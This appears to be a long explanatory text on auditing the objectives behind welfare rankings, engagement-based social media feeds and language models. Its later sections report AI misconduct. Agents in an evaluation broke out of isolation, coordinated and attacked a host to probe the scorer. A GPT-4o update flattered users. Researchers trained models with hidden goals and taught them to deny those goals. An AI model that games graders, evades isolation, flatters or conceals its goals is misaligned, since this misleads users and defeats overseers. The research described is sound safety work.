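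Sometimes an auditor cannot defend the exclusion restriction, because any detail that affects the benefit might also affect how much officials care. The auditor can then fix some of the values and infer the rest, for instance by taking the value of a healthy day from medical research and working out which households the ranking favours. The answer depends on that value, and a reader who disputes it can recalculate the answer with a different one.

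### Checking a rule before anyone adopts it

Most of these objections are less serious before a rule is in force, because designers don't have to guess at their own motives. They can look at the weights a proposed ranking implies and change the ranking if they don't accept those weights.

In 2003 the Mexican government expanded PROGRESA and revised its poverty score to give more priority to older and smaller households. Björkegren and colleagues applied their method to the new score. The implied weight on indigenous households rose from −0.174 to 0.062 (0.005 to 0.196), while the weight on log income shrank from −0.190 to −0.072, so poorer households had less of an advantage. Nearly all the weights were closer to zero under the new score, so their relative sizes are more informative. Doubling a household's income reduced its weight slightly more than removing one member did under the old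 score, but only about half as much under the new one. The government already had data from the early villages, so its designers could have run this calculation before approving the new score and asked whether they meant to favour the poor less.

Outsiders can also run this kind of audit. In their 2026 summary, the researchers suggest that a local charity could audit a proposed vaccine allocation plan and present the results at a public hearing, without needing the officials' permission. The charity would still need estimates of how much the vaccine helps different people.

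In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, Sharma and Wilder (2024) asked a simpler version of the question about ranking people by risk. They used five randomised trials, including grants to very poor families in India, job training in the US and smaller classes in Tennessee. They weighted each person in proportion to e^(α*r*), where *r* is the person's position in the risk ranking, from 0 for the lowest risk to 1 for the highest. They looked for the smallest α at which helping the people at highest risk did more good than helping those who would benefit most.

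When they simulated accurate estimates of who would benefit, α usually had to be at least 3. At that value, a person at the 75th percentile of risk counts about 4.5 times as much as one at the 25th, since e^(3 × 0.5) ≈ 4.5. Some designers would accept that weighting, but others would be surprised that their ranking by risk implied it.

The simulation partly relied on what later happened to each person, so the model had information that no real designer would have. With only the information available in advance, ranking by estimated benefit was often no better than ranking by risk, even for a designer who valued everyone equally. Most of the trials had too little data to predict who would benefit more, so they could not show what values a ranking by risk implied.

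The council has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Its lottery includes only 100 households, whereas Björkegren and colleagues used 6,784 to estimate the effects in Mexico. Ranking more applicants costs almost nothing, but it would make the weights more precise only once the council has good estimates of the benefits. Until then, the council can ask engineers for rough estimates and show its panel some pairs from the proposed list. For example, the list might rank a pensioner whom a boiler would spare 10 cold days above a family it would spare 20. If the panel does not believe that a warm day matters at least twice as much to the pensioner, the council should change the ranking before it installs any boilers.

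## Auditing feeds that rank by engagement

An auditor has to infer the council's values from its ranking, whereas engineers at a social media company write their weights into the code. But those weights apply to clicks and replies, not to how much anyone benefits. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains that platforms depend on advertising, so they want to keep users entertained, but that this aim is too general to decide which post a particular person should see next. Platforms therefore usually use engagement, meaning what users do with posts, as a proxy.

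### From predictions to a ranking

A model first predicts how likely a user is to take each action on a post. The platform then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁ · P(like) + *w*₂ · P(reply) + *w*₃ · P(share) + …

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) report in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that the April 2023 version of Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. In an invented example, a like has a weight of 1, a share has a weight of 2, and only the weight on replies changes.

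| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(share) | Score if a reply counts 1 | Score if a reply counts 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 1% | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| News of a road closure | 12% | 2% | 2% | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| An insult to a political party | 4% | 4% | 2% | 0.12 | 1.16 |

The order reverses completely once a reply is worth more than six likes. A weight of 27 is realistic, because *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) cites code from 2023 in which X, formerly Twitter, weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Both columns use the same predictions, so accuracy tests cannot help here either. The sum also gives a furious reply the same weight as a grateful one.

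### Facebook's points for comments

Facebook changed its weights in early 2018. A CNN story on KEYT's website uses internal documents to describe the new metric, "meaningful social interactions". The metric gave different numbers of points to likes, comments and replies to event invitations, and accounted for the relationship between the poster and the commenter. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he wanted to strengthen bonds between users and improve their well-being, according to the newspaper report excerpted in Slashdot's *WSJ*.

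An internal Facebook note of November 2019 recorded that the metric had quickly helped with the company's engagement problem. But staff who looked at the posts were worried. Political Wire's *Memos Show How Facebook Rewarded Outrage and Toxicity* (2021) reports that they found publishers and political parties turning to outrage and sensationalism, which drew comments and reactions. The researchers also found misinformation, toxicity and violent content "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

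The Wall Street Journal (2021), which obtained the documents, describes a complaint from Jonah Peretti, the head of the media company BuzzFeed. A BuzzFeed post mocking things white people say had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's posts about self-care and animals had trouble reaching anyone. Publishers had learned what earned points, which makes this a case of adversarial Goodhart.

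According to the News Media Alliance, a publishers' trade body, Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that ranking changes were not to blame for "the world's divisions", which had been growing for decades. That is a fair answer to the general charge that Facebook causes polarisation, but it does not address the staff's narrower claim that the change was making the platform angrier. Still, people might share toxic posts under any weights, so the prevalence of toxic reshares does not prove that the weights caused them. A better test would randomly give some users the old weights and others the new ones.

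*How Facebook Fills the Feed* summarises a Washington Post analysis of how Facebook changed the weights on emojis, videos and subjects in its feed formula over several years. An auditor therefore needs to know which weights applied on the day people saw the posts.

### When longer sessions make people worse off

A feed can go wrong for reasons other than advertising. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) imagine a platform that cares only about its users' welfare but can observe only how long they stay. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, although the guest was hoping the bowl would go away.

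In their model, a user has a considered self and an impulsive self. Each post is worth *v* on average to the considered self and costs *W*, the value of doing something else. After each post, the considered self still wants more with probability *q*, which the researchers call span. With probability *p*, which they call moreishness, the post hooks the impulsive self, and the user moves to the next post without thinking. The average number of posts in a session is

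1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*),

and the average benefit to the considered self is

(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

In each formula, the first part covers the posts the user wanted to see and the second covers those the user scrolled through after wanting to stop. If the benefit would be negative, the user doesn't open the app at all. With *v* = 3 and *W* = 1, four feeds compare as follows:

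| Feed | *q* | *p* | Posts per session | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Posts that stay interesting for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| More moreish posts | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 6 |
| Even more moreish posts | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |

The second and third feeds both raise the average session from five posts to nine, but one helps users and the other harms them. A platform that measures only session length cannot tell which is which. If moreishness rises further, to 0.92, the benefit turns negative and the user quits, so the platform would see engagement climb steadily and then collapse.

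Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the feed with the most engagement is worse for users than another available feed, it must either be more moreish than the best feed for users or have a longer span but less valuable posts. A long series of instructional videos has the second fault if one short video would have been enough. Engagement is a good guide when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

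A platform can check for moreishness by asking users how much they had meant to read. Users of the third feed meant to read five posts but read nine, and the four extra posts imply that *p* = 0.8. Minimising this excess would be a poor objective, though, because an app that nobody opened would have an excess of zero.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 US Twitter users through a website for paid online tasks. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person. For comparison, the researchers took the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

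| Outcome | Algorithm's tweets compared with the most recent ones, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger that authors expressed | +0.47 |
| Anger that authors expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger that readers felt | +0.27 |
| Readers' opinion of their own political out-group | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

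Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, and it made them a little happier. The mismatch was in politics, where the algorithm chose angrier tweets that people wanted less. The comparison with recent tweets rules out the simplest defence of the algorithm, that users see angry tweets only because they follow angry people. Recent tweets are not a perfectly neutral baseline, though, because the algorithm's past suggestions influence whom people follow.

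The researchers then simulated a feed of the ten tweets each person had most wanted, out of about twenty. It contained less anger and hostility, almost entirely because it removed tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one largely avoided this side effect. A platform could choose from far more than twenty tweets, and might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome.

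To find the source of such mismatches, Epstein and colleagues compared 715 Americans' stated values, such as caring or tradition, with the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values (an average rank correlation of 0.30), but the values that X's algorithm promoted tended not to (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the promoted values slightly matched those of Republicans.

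People's likes and reposts matched their values well, but Democrats' replies did not, perhaps because they were arguing with posts they disliked. If so, a feed that weights replies heavily would show them more of those posts. The evidence for this explanation is thin because Epstein and colleagues had 961 labelled engagements from 149 people, and only 6.8% of engagements were replies. They call for a causal test.

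### Switching the algorithm on and off

Milli and colleagues measured reactions to single tweets, and those reactions may fade within minutes. Finding lasting effects takes an experiment that changes people's feeds for weeks. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, Facebook's parent company, replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers found no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

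In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) suggest that switching an algorithm off may be the wrong test. In summer 2023, without X's involvement, they randomly assigned 4,965 US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, which required some to switch the algorithm on and others to switch it off.

| Outcome, in standard deviations | Switching on | Switching off |
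|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and polarisation | −0.00 (not significant) | +0.00 (not significant) |

40.9% of people who switched the algorithm on had a negative view of Ukraine's president, compared with 33.4% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The algorithm showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists than the chronological feed did. People who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists, while those who switched it off mostly kept following the same accounts. An auditor who only switches an algorithm off could therefore miss effects that have already happened.

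However, only about a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed, and they had chosen it. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for differences such as age and education, but people who chose that feed may also have had different personalities and reacted differently to the same posts. The political effect came mainly from Republicans and independents.

### Trying five other objectives

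*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested alternatives to engagement-based ranking on Facebook, Reddit and X. A browser extension applied one of five new rankings to each of 9,386 participants' feeds, or left it unchanged, for up to six months around the 2024 US election. The main measure of polarisation combined how warmly people felt towards each party with how comfortable they were having friends from the other party.

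| Change to the feed | Effect on polarisation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Promote compassionate, curious or reasoned posts | Not significant |
| Promote those posts and demote insults and outrage | −0.042 |
| Add news from 95 credible sources | −0.044 |
| Replace political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | Not significant |
| Replace political posts with ones that both parties would probably value | Not significant |

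Across all five, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap in warmth towards the two parties shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, partly because people felt cooler towards their own side. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X, so weakening a platform's own ranking does not always reduce the time people spend there. People also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with the added news and the stereotype-defying posts. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy or support for political violence.

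An effect this small is hard to establish. A simple comparison of averages would need about 21,500 people in each group to detect it reliably. Stray and colleagues needed fewer because they compared people with their own earlier answers, but only 3,739 completed the final survey. They also tested ten main outcomes, and even if the rankings had changed nothing, ten independent tests would produce at least one "significant" result about 40% of the time. However, the estimated effects of all five rankings were in the same direction, and an earlier experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, which demoted hostile political posts on X for ten days, narrowed the gap in warmth by 2.1 points. A small real reduction therefore seems likely, though its exact size is uncertain.

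The effect could be larger if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone. The extension could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and a few thousand volunteers were too few to give publishers a reason to write differently.

### Surveys, bridging and user controls

The most direct remedy is to add a survey answer to the objective. Suppose a model predicts a 70% chance that our user would say yes to more posts like the holiday photo, 50% for the road closure and 10% for the insult. If the platform adds twice that probability to each score and keeps the weight of a reply at 27, the scores become 1.89, 1.70 and 1.36, and the photo returns to the top. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop with experts from seven platforms, who agreed that many platforms already use predicted survey answers and that doing so can keep users coming back. But engagement still dominates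 because surveys yield far less data than clicks.

Economists often trust what people do more than what they say, because answers may not predict behaviour and may reflect what people think the researcher wants to hear. The kidney surveys showed that people can also contradict themselves. Companies that train language models on users' ratings face the same weaknesses.

Ranking posts by what users say they want in surveys also raises a moral objection. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that a user's real preferences are the ones she holds on reflection, but a user who argues with strangers online may see it as taking part in politics. Hiding those posts because of a survey would overrule her choice. Some choices are more considered than others, though, and a platform can give more weight to whom people follow and whether they return than to what makes them pause. This respects their choices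 better than treating every reply as a request for more of the same.

Bridging measures reward approval across divided groups. Suppose 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve of one post, and 40% of each approve of another. In an evenly split audience, the first post has the higher average approval, 45% to 40%. A bridging measure that multiplies the two shares ranks the second higher, 0.16 to 0.08. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, one ranking used a language model to estimate what each party's average supporter would value. It had no significant effect on polarisation and reduced time on X. The more successful "bridging" ranking scored the wording of posts, using compassionate language as a proxy for bringing people together. Publishers could learn to use such language to raise their scores, as they learned to write for Facebook's points.

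With user controls, a platform doesn't have to choose one objective for everybody. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) mentions a tool that lets people re-rank their feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. But 76% of participants in Gauthier and colleagues' study were using X's default feed, and Milli and colleagues cite research in which people struggled to get what they wanted even with controls. Controls are worth offering, but most people will probably still see the platform's default feed.

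### What platforms disclose

X publishes more about how its feed ranks posts than its rivals do. Its older code revealed individual weights. *X just open sourced its algorithm*, from the newsletter helloai, lists about −369 for a post that a user reports and +75 for a reply that the author engages with. In January 2026, X released a new version that replaced manual rules with a model based on xAI's Grok, according to PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets*. Elon Musk, X's owner, promised an update every four weeks. dicemanorama's unofficial guide to the May 2026 version describes a weighted sum of 19 predicted actions, with negative weights for unwanted ones.

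Publishing more code has not necessarily made X's ranking easier to inspect. Gregor Wiedemann, quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, considers the new release less transparent than it looks. He notes that earlier versions revealed a preference for Musk's posts, whereas a trained model now controls the selection. A preference that a model learns from data doesn't appear as a line of code.

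Glitchwire's *X Open-Sources Its Algorithm Again* claims that no other major platform publishes its ranking code. Much of what outsiders know about Facebook's weights comes from leaked documents, and Milli and colleagues rely on a 2021 press report for the actions TikTok predicts. Auditors still have to collect feeds from volunteers and ask them what they wanted to see, unless a law gives auditors access to a platform's own data.

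## Auditing language models against what their developers intended

A language model writes its own answers instead of ranking existing posts as a feed does, so its developers can't just set a weight for each kind of click. A behaviour specification such as OpenAI's Model Spec sets out their intentions in ordinary language, but training requires scores, so developers must also find ways to score answers. An auditor can then check whether the model follows the specification and whether the specification describes the right behaviour.

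### Where the objective comes from

Developers start with a base model, which has learned to predict text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company then trains the model for ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains it on ideal answers that people or existing models wrote. Then it has the model answer prompts, scores the answers, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and in line with the company's Model Spec, and whether users like it. These signals and their relative weights are the model's objective.

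Suppose a user asks whether to spend her savings on opening a café. Each source of scores can go wrong in its own way:

| Source of the score | What it measures | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgements | Which of two answers a person prefers | People prefer praise for the plan to a warning about the rent. |
| AI judgements | Whether a second model thinks the answer follows the specification | The second model misreads a rule, or the rule is badly worded. |
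| Reward model | Which answer people would probably prefer, based on earlier judgements | It overrates some unusual answers, and training makes those more common. |
| Automatic grader | Whether the answer passes a fixed check, such as whether a budget adds up | The budget adds up but leaves out the rent. |

Developers usually fit a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula that the kidney researchers used, but they put the scores on a logarithmic scale. An answer that scores one point higher than another should therefore win about 73% of comparisons between the two.

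### How far to trust a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when developers optimise too hard against a reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. In one experiment, they generated *n* answers to each prompt and kept the one that a smaller model scored highest. As *n* grew, the gold score of the chosen answers rose and then fell.

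The gain in gold score followed the formula

*d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model's behaviour. The constant α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how soon the smaller model's errors outweigh the gain. For this way of choosing answers, the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1.0 when *n* is about 150. It is still 0.95 at 1,000 answers, but drops to 0.66 at 60,000. The researchers chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000, which is a stronger test than fitting data they had already seen.

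If the smaller models' errors had been well-behaved random noise, the gold score would have kept rising, though more slowly than the smaller models' own scores. The fall therefore suggests a more serious kind of Goodhart failure than the regressional one. In a second set of experiments, the researchers trained the model against the reward with a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, and did not raise the gold score the model reached at a given divergence from that behaviour. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

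More recent work estimates how far developers can go with a given amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(ln *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* is the limit on KL divergence. The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit, so the divergence a developer allows should grow with the logarithm of the data. Progress is slow, because going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln *M* and raises the possible gain by only 41%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results.

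Both studies used a large model in place of people, so the labels contained either no errors or random ones. Real people, however, can share a bias. If most users prefer flattery, a reward model trained on a million more comparisons will predict that preference more accurately. As with the insurer's perfect prediction of costs, more data does not solve the problem.

### When the agents study the grader

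Automatic graders are attractive for mathematics and coding because flattery can't change whether a program passes its tests. But passing the tests is still a proxy for doing the job, and a capable model may find it easier to pass them without doing the job.

In July 2026, agents (language models that carry out long tasks on computers) run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. In August, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to METR, the agents seemed to act mainly out of interest in how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less to steal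 the answers.

Motives are hard to establish from logs, and METR's wording is cautious. If METR is right, the agents had shifted their focus from the task to the score. An evaluator who looked only at the final scores would not have noticed this, so even when grading is automatic, someone needs to read at least a sample of what the agents did during the task.

### The update that flattered its users

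The best-documented mismatch between a language model's objective and its specification arose in ordinary conversation. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, so the fault lay in the training and testing.

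The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose two answers to the café question get these scores:

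| Answer | Main signal | Chance of a thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|
| Warns that the rent is too high | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Praises the user's courage | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If the thumbs-up makes up 20% of the total, the warning scores 0.72 and the praise 0.58. If it makes up 40%, the praise scores higher, at 0.66 to 0.64. Two changes that each moved 20% of the weight towards pleasing the user would therefore pass if tested separately, but together they would reward the wrong answer.

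OpenAI tested the combined update before release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial comparing the new version with the old seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems. The company gave the favourable evaluation and trial results more weight than a few testers' unease, and released the update.

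The user trial was a weak check on this change because it measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which the update had been trained to improve. A more independent test would be to submit the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compare the ratings. If the model's advice is honest, the two ratings should be about the same.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would catch flattery that users come to regret, but not flattery that keeps them happy for months while they make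 bad decisions.

The second report, published on 2 May, changed the criteria for release. OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as grounds for stopping a launch, even if user trials went well and nobody could measure the problem precisely. It also promised tests for sycophancy, more weight for hands-on testing, and in some cases an early trial with volunteers. These changes address the failure, because testers had noticed something the metrics had not shown. However, OpenAI did not say how many uneasy testers it would take to stop a launch, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the company was keeping this promise.

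### Can anyone follow the specification?

Before checking a model against its specification, an auditor should find out whether the specification's rules are consistent. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) did this for OpenAI's Model Spec in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*. They analysed only its text, not any model's behaviour. They divided it into 405 rules and recorded when each rule applies, what it requires and how much authority it has. Two rules of equal authority are inconsistent if they both apply to some possible situation and no answer can satisfy both.

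Checking every pair of rules would have taken more than 80,000 comparisons, so the researchers sorted related rules into 32 groups and had a language model look for conflicts within each. For each conflict, the model had to describe a specific situation and explain why the rest of the document did not resolve it. It reported 13 possible inconsistencies, and the researchers confirmed five by hand, at about $11 each.

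In one of the five, a user asks for explanatory comments on code that contains a syntax error, and wants only the code back. One rule forbids changing anything the user did not ask to change, and under another the code should run, so the model breaks a rule whether or not it corrects the error. A sensible programmer would probably correct the error and mention it, but the user has ruled out any text besides the code. OpenAI's developers responded positively to the findings and began discussing them.

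The method found five confirmed conflicts among 405 rules, but nobody knows how many it missed. It ignores conflicts between rules of different authority because the Model Spec already states which rule takes priority.

A specification can also be silent or vague. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such gaps by finding prompts on which models disagree. They drew random pairs of values from a list of 3,307 and had language models write requests that set the two values against each other. In one request, the user wants a paragraph promising a company's board that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. Doing what the user asks here conflicts with giving sound business advice.

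The researchers collected answers from 12 models to more than 300,000 such requests. For each value, they scored every answer from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores. The models disagreed widely on more than 70,000 requests.

Three language models then judged whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. All five models failed on 1.1% of a random sample of requests, and on 5.1% of the requests on which the OpenAI models had disagreed. Xie and colleagues argue that when five very different answers all break the rules, the rules are probably at fault, since a consistent specification should permit at least one of them. This is a reasonable way to find possible flaws in the specification, but five related models can also share a weakness. The researchers add that disagreement may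 come from differences in training, and that a flaw every model handles the same way would cause no disagreement.

Some answers differed widely and still passed. For example, when a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all the OpenAI models declined to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves, and others just refused. The judges accepted both responses because the specification did not rank them.

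The judges also disagreed with one another. For example, a parent wanted a home-school science course that left out evolution and climate change. One judge accepted the course because it contained nothing false, while another rejected it because leaving out established science made it inaccurate. On average, the judges flagged about 40% of answers as problematic, so two judges flagging that many at random would have agreed about 52% of the time. They actually agreed about 72% of the time, which is 42% of the way from chance to perfect agreement (a kappa of 0.42). Any score that depends on such judges has the same uncertainty.

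### Checking answers against the rules

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes as a minimum standard that a developer's model should follow the developer's own rules when the same model is the judge. The study tested 16 models from six developers on three sets of rules, with 20 prompts for each rule. The table shows the results when a model judged its own answers.

| Developer of the rules and the model | Rules | Prompts | Answers judged to comply |
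|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49 | 980 | 81.6% |
| OpenAI | 46 | 920 | 75.9% |
| Google | 23 | 460 | 64.0% |

These figures are not a fair ranking of the developers, because the researchers tested each model against different rules. Google's rules came from a 2022 research project on a dialogue system called Sparrow, while OpenAI's dated from 2025. The figures also do not estimate how often the models break rules in everyday use, because the researchers chose prompts that would draw out a range of good and bad answers.

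Scores for individual rules are also imprecise. If a model complies on 16 of 20 prompts, its true rate for prompts of that kind could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. An auditor needs hundreds of prompts for a single rule to tell whether a new version of the model follows it better than the old version did.

A flawed rule caused one low score. OpenAI's specification told the model to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice, with a disclaimer about its lack of expertise. In one test case, the judges gave failing grades to models that explained how to perform CPR, which could save someone's life. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the judges followed the rule's narrow wording and missed its purpose. Training a model with the same judges would teach it to withhold the CPR instructions.

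Using several judges does not solve this if they all read the rule the same way. When the researchers averaged the scores of three judges from different developers, the results were close to those from self-judging. That makes simple favouritism less likely, but all three could still make the same mistake.

People can estimate a judge's error rates by checking a sample of its verdicts. Suppose a judge passes 800 of 1,000 answers. Human reviewers check 100 of the passes and find 10 violations, then check 100 of the failures and find 40 acceptable answers. These rates imply that about 720 of the passed answers and 80 of the failed ones are acceptable. The total is 800, so the judge's overall pass rate is right even though it misjudged about 160 answers. If the developer trains the model on these verdicts, the training will reward about 80 violations and penalise about 80 acceptable answers.

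*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's own test suite for measuring how well models follow the Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe describe the Spec as a "north star" towards which the company keeps adjusting its systems. OpenAI therefore does not claim that its models already follow every rule, and an auditor should treat the Spec as a statement of intent.

Even perfect compliance would not show that the rules are good. The public can object to a rule that is clear and consistent, as some participants in OpenAI's ranking exercise did. Rules also leave things out, and optimising an incomplete objective can make people worse off, as in the example of the ten engineers.

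### Values in real conversations

Auditors can study real conversations instead of inventing prompts. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) started with 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's language model, during one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which the answers depended on judgement more than on facts. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models read the conversations and label the values that each side expressed. If a user complains about her job and Claude suggests that she propose a new role for herself, the label might be "personal agency".

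The researchers found 3,307 different values in Claude's answers. Helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%) were the most common. Others, such as "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice, depended on the subject. Claude supported the user's values in 42.7% of conversations and resisted them in 5.4%, mostly when users wanted something harmful or unethical. In most of the remaining conversations, the user expressed no clear value.

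This is some evidence that Claude behaves as Anthropic intended, since the company trains it to be helpful, honest and harmless. The method also found rare unwanted values, such as "dominance" and "amorality". Each appeared in fewer than 0.16% of conversations, and most in about 0.01%, or roughly 30 conversations. They tended to come from similar tasks, so the researchers passed them to Anthropic's safety teams as possible cases of users getting round the model's training. A test with a few thousand invented prompts could easily have missed values this rare.

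However, Claude was judging its own behaviour, and the researchers acknowledge that a model trained to be helpful may be inclined to see helpfulness. Human reviewers agreed with the labels in 98.8% of the cases they checked, which is reassuring about the labels Claude chose but less so about any values it missed.

The labels also don't show whether the advice was good. When Claude supported a user's values, it expressed the same value as the user 20.1% of the time. Huang and colleagues leave it to further research whether Claude was responding appropriately or flattering users in these cases. A proper outcome audit would involve asking the woman with the café, a year later, whether the advice had helped her.

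### Searching for an objective nobody disclosed

All these audits start with a list of rules or with values that are visible in the answers. It is harder to find a goal that the model has picked up in training and does not reveal. Researchers practise by deliberately giving a model such a goal and testing whether other people or tools can find it. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) credits Marks and colleagues with introducing this kind of audit earlier that year. They used a reward model with exploitable faults to train a misaligned model, then compared how well different auditing techniques helped to diagnose it.

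One model is too few to show which techniques work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 in *AuditBench*. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They trained each behaviour into models in two ways, using either example conversations or invented documents that described the model as having the behaviour. They then trained each model in one of two ways not to admit the behaviour when asked.

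The auditor, another language model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each target and then made ten guesses about what the target was hiding. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers audited each target 16 times with each set of tools.

| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus summaries of the target's behaviour in a standard set of test scenarios | 30.9% |
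| Chat, plus a tool that altered the target's internal workings to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a second model that wrote many varied openings for the target to continue | 58.0% |

Extra information did not always help. With the standard scenarios, the auditor detected that a model deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone, but it found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 runs, down from 60 with chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues found that even when a tool produced good evidence, the auditor might not use it, might lose it among irrelevant details, or might fail to draw the right conclusion.

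The best tool succeeded mostly on models that had learned their behaviour from documents. On one group of these, it succeeded 86.6% of the time. It helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all when those models had also had the stronger training against confession. GPT-4o became sycophantic because training rewarded certain answers, not because it had been trained on documents about flattery. Hidden goals that arise by accident may therefore be more like the difficult cases, though they might also come without any training in concealment.

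The success rates look generous because the auditor gets ten guesses. It would also have listed ten suspicions about an ordinary model. In real use, nobody knows whether there is anything to find, so a developer needs to know how often an audit raises false alarms. The benchmark could measure this by including some unmodified models and letting the auditor answer "nothing". A stronger auditor might find more and raise fewer false alarms, since Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models.

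*Spilling the Beans* explores another approach, which is to train the model to report its own objectives. This requires no access to the model's internals or original training data. An auditor would still need to check the reports against the model's behaviour, because a model could learn to confess to whatever the auditor seems to expect.

### Behaving well in the test

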